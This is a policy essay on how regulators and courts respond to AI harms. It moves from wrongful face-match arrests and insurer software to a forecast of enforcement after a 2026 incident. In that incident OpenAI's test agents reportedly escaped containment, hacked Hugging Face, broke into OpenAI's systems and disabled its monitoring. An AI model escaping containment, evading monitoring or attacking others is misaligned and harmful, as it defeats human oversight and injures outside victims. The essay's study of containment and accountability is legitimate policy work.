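Wrongful arrests after face matches follow a similar pattern. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 because software had matched his driver's licence photo to a blurry shoplifting video. Police in the city wrongly arrested two more people after face matches. Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. Among the incidents in which a government system harmed the public, Richards and colleagues found only one response, which concerned these Detroit arrests. They call the lack of response to the others worrying.

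This private settlement changed police practice more directly than a fine might have, but it depended on a plaintiff with a strong case, a willing legal charity and a defendant that could not claim a state's immunity. The Justice Department can sue police forces over patterns of misconduct, but it has mostly used that power in cases about the use of force, stops and searches. The clearest exception is again in Europe, where Sweden fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. That fine was for handling the data unlawfully, and nobody had to show a mistaken arrest.

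### Insurers and employers

In November 2023 the families of two elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care. They allege that the insurer cut off care when the estimated time ran out, that about nine in ten appeals succeeded, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge allowed the contract claims to go ahead.

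If the figures are right, the system makes many errors and few patients appeal. The success rate on appeal probably overstates the error rate, because people with strong claims are more likely to appeal. But a regulator that waited for complaints would hear from only one patient in 500.

The FTC and CFPB, the best-known federal AI enforcers, have little authority over insurance. A 1945 law leaves most insurance regulation to the states and keeps the FTC out where a state already regulates, and the CFPB's statute largely excludes insurance. State insurance departments work mainly through examinations, which seldom make headlines. Since 2024, Medicare rules have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and since 2025 California has barred health insurers from letting an algorithm alone deny care as medically unnecessary. Enforcement therefore looks scarcer than it is, partly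 because no AI tracker follows these regulators' cases. Private plaintiffs have also brought some cases. The list by Chien and colleagues includes a suit accusing State Farm of flagging Black homeowners' claims for extra scrutiny, and an older suit over Allstate's credit scores that settled.

Software that manages workers also leads to cases in the United States, though they are seldom described as AI cases. In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. A search for "algorithm" would probably miss this case, and the law behind it deals more with whether workers are told their quotas than with whether the software sets them sensibly.

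Data protection authorities have examined the systems themselves more closely. Italy's Garante fined two delivery companies, Foodinho (€2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024) and Deliveroo (€2.5 million), over how they handled riders' data and used algorithms to manage riders. France's authority fined Amazon's warehouse company in late 2023 for, among other things, tracking how long workers' scanners stood idle. American workers have no general data protection law, and those who think an app has fired them unfairly usually have no claim unless they can tie the dismissal to discrimination, pay or union activity.

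### Small losses and private ones

Suppose a pricing model overcharges two million customers by $3 each. The company gains $6 million, but no customer loses enough to make pursuing it worthwhile. The law can cover this, because the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness says that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, but nobody notices the overcharge.

People can notice a loss when it appears on a document they read, such as the overdraft charges on Hello Digit customers' bank statements. Credit reports are also documents people can check, which helps explain why they draw 5.8 million complaints. When a model offers a customer a worse interest rate, the customer has no such record of the loss because they never see the better offer.

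Harm inside a company draws the fewest cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies at most a few percent of each year's reported incidents as happening before a system's release. This could be because testing is safe or because journalists don't hear about the harm it causes. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which came to light through its victim, favors the second explanation.

Mandatory reporting is less useful to outside researchers than it could be. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires authorities to publish the incident reports they receive. A researcher could therefore see every enforcement action and still not know how many reports led to no action.

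### Fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) offered an explanation for why oversight follows complaints. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, they asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect the agencies it supervises. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations, from "fire alarms", in which legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups report violations. They thought fire alarms usually served legislators better, because legislators spend no time on agencies that follow the rules and get credit from voters for fixing complaints.

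The theory was about Congress and agencies, but it also fits agencies and companies fairly well. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that consumer reports help "target our investigatory resources". Alarms work when people know they have been hurt and who did it. A woman whom Grok undressed in a photo knew both, but a patient whose insurer stopped paying may not know that software was involved.

A complaint system can also receive so many complaints that it stops being useful. The CFPB now tells people to dispute errors with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency, because it says the old system undermined the procedure Congress had laid down. This should reduce abusive complaints, but it will also reduce some real ones, because people who have already argued with a credit bureau often give up.

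The obvious remedy is for regulators to look for these harms without waiting for complaints, and a few do. Ofcom tested Grok from its own accounts. Bank examiners can inspect a lending model without any complaint, although the OCC has deferred its upcoming fair lending exams. This work needs staff, and the FTC has had between 1,100 and 1,300 people in recent years for all its consumer protection and competition work, down from about 1,700 around 1980. The agency receives 3 million fraud reports a year and has enough lawyers for a few dozen fraud cases, so it makes sense to pick cases with many victims and clear evidence, such as DoNotPay's advertisements, over a subtle bias in a pricing model.

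### Which disputes survive

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why the cases that reach a judge are a poor sample of all disputes. Both sides estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. Call the plaintiff's estimate *p*, the defendant's *d* and the sum at stake *J*. If a trial costs the two of them *C* in total and a settlement costs them *S*, they go to trial only if

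(*p* − *d*) × *J* > *C* − *S*

Suppose an agency and a company are fighting over $1 million, and their combined costs would be $250,000 for a trial or $50,000 for a settlement. They will go to court only if the agency's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the company's estimate. If the agency thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, the company thinks the agency has a 60% chance, and they split the costs equally, any settlement between $600,000 and $700,000 leaves both better off than a trial.

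Clear cases tend to settle because both sides can predict the outcome, which leaves the close cases for trial. Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of tried cases whether the law is strict or lax. A regulator's win rate in court is therefore a very poor measure of how much misconduct it catches.

The model fits public enforcement only loosely. An agency's settlements usually appear as public consent orders, so they leave a record that private settlements don't. A company may also have more at stake than the sum in the complaint, if losing would invite other suits, and that pushes it towards settling. The disputes that leave no public record are the ones the agency drops after a quiet fix or never opens. Stewart's data include 34 resolved cases brought by government agencies, and in all of them the agency had obtained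 evidence about the system. Agencies probably fail to get such evidence sometimes, and don't file when that happens.

People without an agency's powers still file cases, but most lose or are left waiting. Of the 28 cases in which challengers got no evidence, 17 were still unresolved, a far larger share than in the other cases. Four people without evidence had received detailed reasons for the decision against them, but all four lost. Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin partly based on a risk score called COMPAS, could not find out how the program weighted his answers. In 2016 the state's highest court accepted that the secrecy was a problem but upheld the sentence.

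Stewart coded the cases alone, and four cases is a very small number, so the exact rates matter less than the direction. Plaintiffs with weak claims may also fail to get evidence because judges can see that the claims are weak. In six suits over what social media platforms' algorithms recommended or allowed, plaintiffs had full access to the facts and still lost, largely because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

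### When no case is the right result

Some areas with few cases don't need enforcement. Several of the 200 AI complaints at the FTC are about usage limits on paid chatbot plans, and a few are from people who confused a cryptocurrency service with xAI. Suing over these would waste an agency's time. New York could have brought a bad case over Apple Card if it had looked at less data.

Other harms have a regulator that AI enforcement lists leave out. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among their incidents, but the lists barely cover cars. The US road safety agency handles these crashes. It requires manufacturers to report them and can press for recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over how its Autopilot feature kept drivers attentive. A count of AI enforcement actions would put the action rate for these crashes near zero, even though that one recall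 covered nearly every Tesla on American roads.

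## Does the record predict how advanced AI will be policed?

Even with large gaps, the record could be a good guide to what regulators will do next if they treat new harms much as they treated old ones. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best test so far because it was a new kind of harm and several authorities have since responded to it.

This section sets out what the cases known at the end of June 2026 implied about a serious incident at a leading AI developer, then compares that with events up to early December. Of the 13 matters compared earlier, 12 were public by the end of June, and the other is the intrusion itself. Because the forecast was written after the event, hindsight could make it look more accurate than it is, so most items below come from simple counts of those 12 matters.

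### What the cases implied in June 2026

Ten of the 12 matters had an American enforcer. In the four of these that became public after 2024 (Earnest, Character.AI, Grok and ChatGPT), states were the first American authorities to act. Counting all ten would instead point to the FTC or the CFPB acting first, because federal agencies brought six.

The recent cases are the better guide, because the federal government pulled back deliberately. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review what they had done under the previous administration's AI order. DiResta describes the result at the FTC as a "dual approach", in which the agency kept suing over false claims but cut back enforcement over what AI products can do. A forecaster in June should therefore have expected states to move first, probably with a joint letter like the ones about chatbots and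 Grok, and the FTC to stay out unless the developer had lied in its marketing.

Outsiders had exposed the problem in at least six of the 12 matters, so a victim, a reporter or a family would probably trigger a case against advanced AI. The case would probably allege deception, which featured in five of the ten American matters, including both chatbot cases.

How quickly the record suggests regulators will act depends on which cases are counted. Across the ten American cases, the median time from the trigger to a lawsuit, complaint or settlement was about two and a half years. For the latest four, it was about 16 months. The fastest was Baltimore's suit over Grok, filed 78 days after the trigger.

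All seven completed American cases had ended in settlements, so the likely remedy was a consent order that required testing and keeping evidence, plus a payment that would be very small for a company of OpenAI's size.

### How the forecast did

| Item | Forecast | Events by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authority | States, by joint letter | 15 states wrote within two weeks | Right |
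| Trigger | Someone outside government | Hugging Face found the intruders | Right |
| Legal theory | Deceptive safety claims | Deception, alongside public nuisance | Mostly right |
| FTC | Stays out unless the marketing was false | Investigating several developers | Doubtful |
| First lawsuit | 16 months to two and a half years | 85 days, or 118 for California's | Much too slow |
| Remedy | Consent order, modest payment | None yet | Too early |
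| Survives a challenge | Usually, because companies settle | No ruling yet | Too early |

The day counts start on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported the states' letter on August 4. The 85-day count ends on October 14, when eight states included claims about the agents in their suits over ChatGPT. On November 16, California filed the first state suit mainly about the agents.

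Some of the correct predictions were easy. Regulators had no inspectors inside OpenAI, so the news had to come from a victim, the company or a leak. Predicting that states would act was harder, since in 2024 most people would have named the FTC. Predicting that the states would focus on deception was also a real success. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and Alabama is investigating under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

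The nuisance claim was the hardest part of California's case to predict from the record. No completed case among the 12 used that theory. The one forerunner was Florida's nuisance claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT, made in June.

The forecast was least accurate on speed. Only Baltimore had sued faster. One reason for the speed is that OpenAI admitted the basic facts, whereas the FTC had to piece together Rite Aid's errors from incomplete logs. States were also already looking at the company. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that a coalition had served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12. The subpoena covered advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering its users), and model development, but the report mentions neither agents nor the security of testing. A month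 before the attack, the states were preparing for another round of chatbot cases.

The FTC result is harder to judge. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency had confirmed the investigation, which also covers other AI companies. This may be consistent with the agency's decision to cancel its Rytr order to avoid burdening innovation, because Ferguson's objection in Rytr concerned misuse by customers, and the agents here were OpenAI's own. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the FTC's position is that a company is responsible for its agents under consumer protection law. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that criminal hacking laws reach as far. The main federal one punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended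 the attack.

The European outcome may be clear soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission could open formal cases in December or January. Officially, it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. In the United States, the first informative event will probably be a ruling on whether California's nuisance claim can go ahead. A settlement before then would fit the forecast but leave the theory untested.

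### What twelve cases can rule out

None of the 12 earlier matters concerned an AI agent that attacked someone without instructions, but 12 cases are far too few to show that regulators rarely act on such attacks.

Suppose a share *p* of all AI enforcement actions were about agents, and the 12 matters were random draws. The chance of finding no agent case among them would be (1 − *p*)¹². That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 22%:

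(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

A sample of 12 could plausibly contain no cases about agents even if more than a fifth of all actions concerned them. With 13 cases, the upper limit on that share would still be 21%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 cases with none about agents, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Troutman Pepper Locke counted 36 AI activities up to April 2026, one of them tagged as cyber misuse. By the same method, the true share of cyber misuse could be as high as 13%. At least eight of the 36 were guidance or letters.

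The 12 matters were also chosen for their good documentation rather than at random, and OpenAI is the defendant in two of them. A bigger problem is that agents able to carry out a days-long hack barely existed before 2026, so earlier enforcement actions could hardly have involved them.

A forecaster needs to know how often incidents of this kind lead to enforcement action. Before July there were no comparable public incidents to calculate a rate from. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents, and states appear to have sued only OpenAI over them. One in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

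The enforcement rate is far lower when counted by incident instead of by company. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), developers were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such incidents. Its examples include a false report to Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. If there were thousands, almost none will ever lead to a separate case. But the figure comes from a plaintiff and probably mixes serious attacks with trivial ones.

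Four advocacy groups filed that complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI companies on November 12, four days before California sued, which complicates the question of who acts first. The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as the state but seek only an injunction. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

### Why the pattern may continue

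The main laws enforcers use are old and change slowly. Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the FTC Act in 1938, and public nuisance law is centuries older. New technology arrives faster than new statutes, so enforcers keep applying the same laws.

They also describe new harms in familiar terms. The headline of *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the intrusion a "massive artificial intelligence data breach." That puts an attack by autonomous software in a category that attorneys general know how to handle. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the 15-state letter similarly cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

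Regulators have a practical reason to favor deception cases, because a court can decide one without ruling on how safe a test environment should be. AI developers have also published many assurances about safety that regulators could use in such cases.

A company could reduce that exposure by promising less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but a developer can still write one so vague that it is hard to violate.

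State enforcement also depends less on the White House than federal enforcement does. All 15 states behind the August letter had Republican attorneys general, while California's Rob Bonta is a Democrat. The two sides disagree about most things, including how much to regulate AI, but both saw an advantage in pursuing OpenAI. A change of president would probably do little to alter that.

### What could break it

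Federal law could end the states' role in policing AI. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phones and broadcasting, opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

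A federal override of state AI laws might make the enforcement record a better guide. Its obvious targets would be statutes written for AI, such as SB 53. General consumer protection law would be harder to displace, so states would rely even more on deception claims. But a broad enough act of Congress could stop state enforcement altogether.

New frontier laws are a bigger problem for prediction, and this has already happened in Europe. The Commission's AI Office used the AI Act, which no earlier case had tested. A forecaster relying on the 12 matters would have expected a European response from a data protection authority, as with Clearview and ChatGPT, or from a platform regulator, as with Grok. Reading the legislation would have led to a better forecast than reading only the cases, because the August start date for the AI Office's powers was public.

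The AI Office also does not wait for complaints. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that its first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, not only the two companies with known incidents. One topic was whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. Among the 12 matters, only Ofcom's own testing of Grok came close to this kind of supervision. But the requests went out after the summer's incidents, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing, so the AI Office has yet to show that it can catch a problem before an incident occurs.

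Risks with no victim outside the company are the hardest to fit into the past pattern of enforcement. According to California, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems or disabled its monitoring, and no customer could have complained about that. These facts came out because OpenAI disclosed some of them and because the Hugging Face attack had put the company under scrutiny.

One public incident can therefore expose many hidden ones, but this depends on the first incident being visible and survivable, and on the company answering subpoenas. California says OpenAI did not answer its subpoenas properly.

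### Two earlier tests

Drug safety is another field that has faced this question. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law at the time did not require companies to test drugs for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product mainly because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000.

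Anyone who knew the FDA's earlier cases, many of which concerned false labels, could have predicted the charge, but not that within a year Congress would require companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A reform bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933 was a better clue to that. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it puts much less pressure on legislators. But past cases would be a poor guide to what follows an AI disaster, because legislators could again change the law.

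Data breaches are a slower and less dramatic example. The FTC's early case against the drugmaker Eli Lilly, settled in 2002, was about a broken promise. The company had revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders related to the antidepressant Prozac. In 2005 the agency charged the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club with unfairness over weak security, without alleging a false promise. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could use unfairness in this way.

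Someone who had studied those cases in 2010 would have predicted several features of later privacy enforcement, including the agencies involved, the focus on broken promises and the twenty-year orders, but probably not the subjects of the cases. Troutman Pepper Locke says the states once concentrated largely on breaches and began to look much more closely at everyday data practices around 2022. Of the 307 state activities in its list, 203 concern privacy and only 68 cybersecurity, while 78 involve children's data. The list starts in 2020 and includes guidance, so it is better evidence that the subjects changed than of exactly when or by how much.

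Enforcers were also slow to start acting before breaches happened. Even in early 2026, only four of the state activities concerned cybersecurity, and three of those targeted weak security with no preceding breach. The firm expects more because California now requires some businesses to have an independent security audit every year, certified by an executive under penalty of perjury. The state can bring a case over a false certificate before anyone steals data.

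If AI enforcement follows the same course as data security, deception cases like California's would come first, then unfairness cases about weak containment, and then cases that don't require an incident. That sequence took roughly two decades in data security.

### Penalties afterwards or rules beforehand

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared holding companies liable after harm occurs with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works well when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it saves money because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules set in advance work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that a combination is often best.

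A developer's inability to pay weakens deterrence even if courts work perfectly. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could improve its containment enough to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The improvement is worth 0.9% of $100 billion, or $900 million a year, to society. But the developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so the improvement saves it only 0.9% of that, or $90 million a year. If it weighed only the money, it would refuse to make the improvement at a cost of $200 million a year, even though the benefit to society would be far greater.

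The gap is smaller for Google or Meta, which could pay for far more damage. Managers also care about their reputations and staying out of prison. The penalties in California's suit have a different weakness, since they depend on the number of violations, which has little to do with how much danger the agents created.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to keep liability useful. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can afford to pay, and base the amount on the disaster it risked. Developers would also have to carry insurance. The Hugging Face attack is close to the ideal case for this approach, because the measurable loss was modest and the conduct may have risked much worse. But a judge or jury would have to put a number on a catastrophe that did not happen,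 and companies and regulators disagree about that number by large factors.

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) for prior rules on the most advanced models, including safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences. They stressed that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that models can spread quickly after release, which makes later penalties much less useful. They also acknowledged that licensing could protect large incumbents from competition. Shavell's worry about cost is weaker here than in most industries, because only a handful of companies build such models.

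But a licence to release a model would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test. Any rule meant to prevent a repeat has to cover testing. The AI Act may largely exempt testing, and SB 53 covers it only indirectly.

California had already imposed something like a prior rule on OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The attack still happened, so requiring a committee is evidently not enough to prevent one.

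The lawsuit could produce a stricter version. If Bonta wins the order he wants, OpenAI would have to follow testing rules before the next incident, but its competitors would not.
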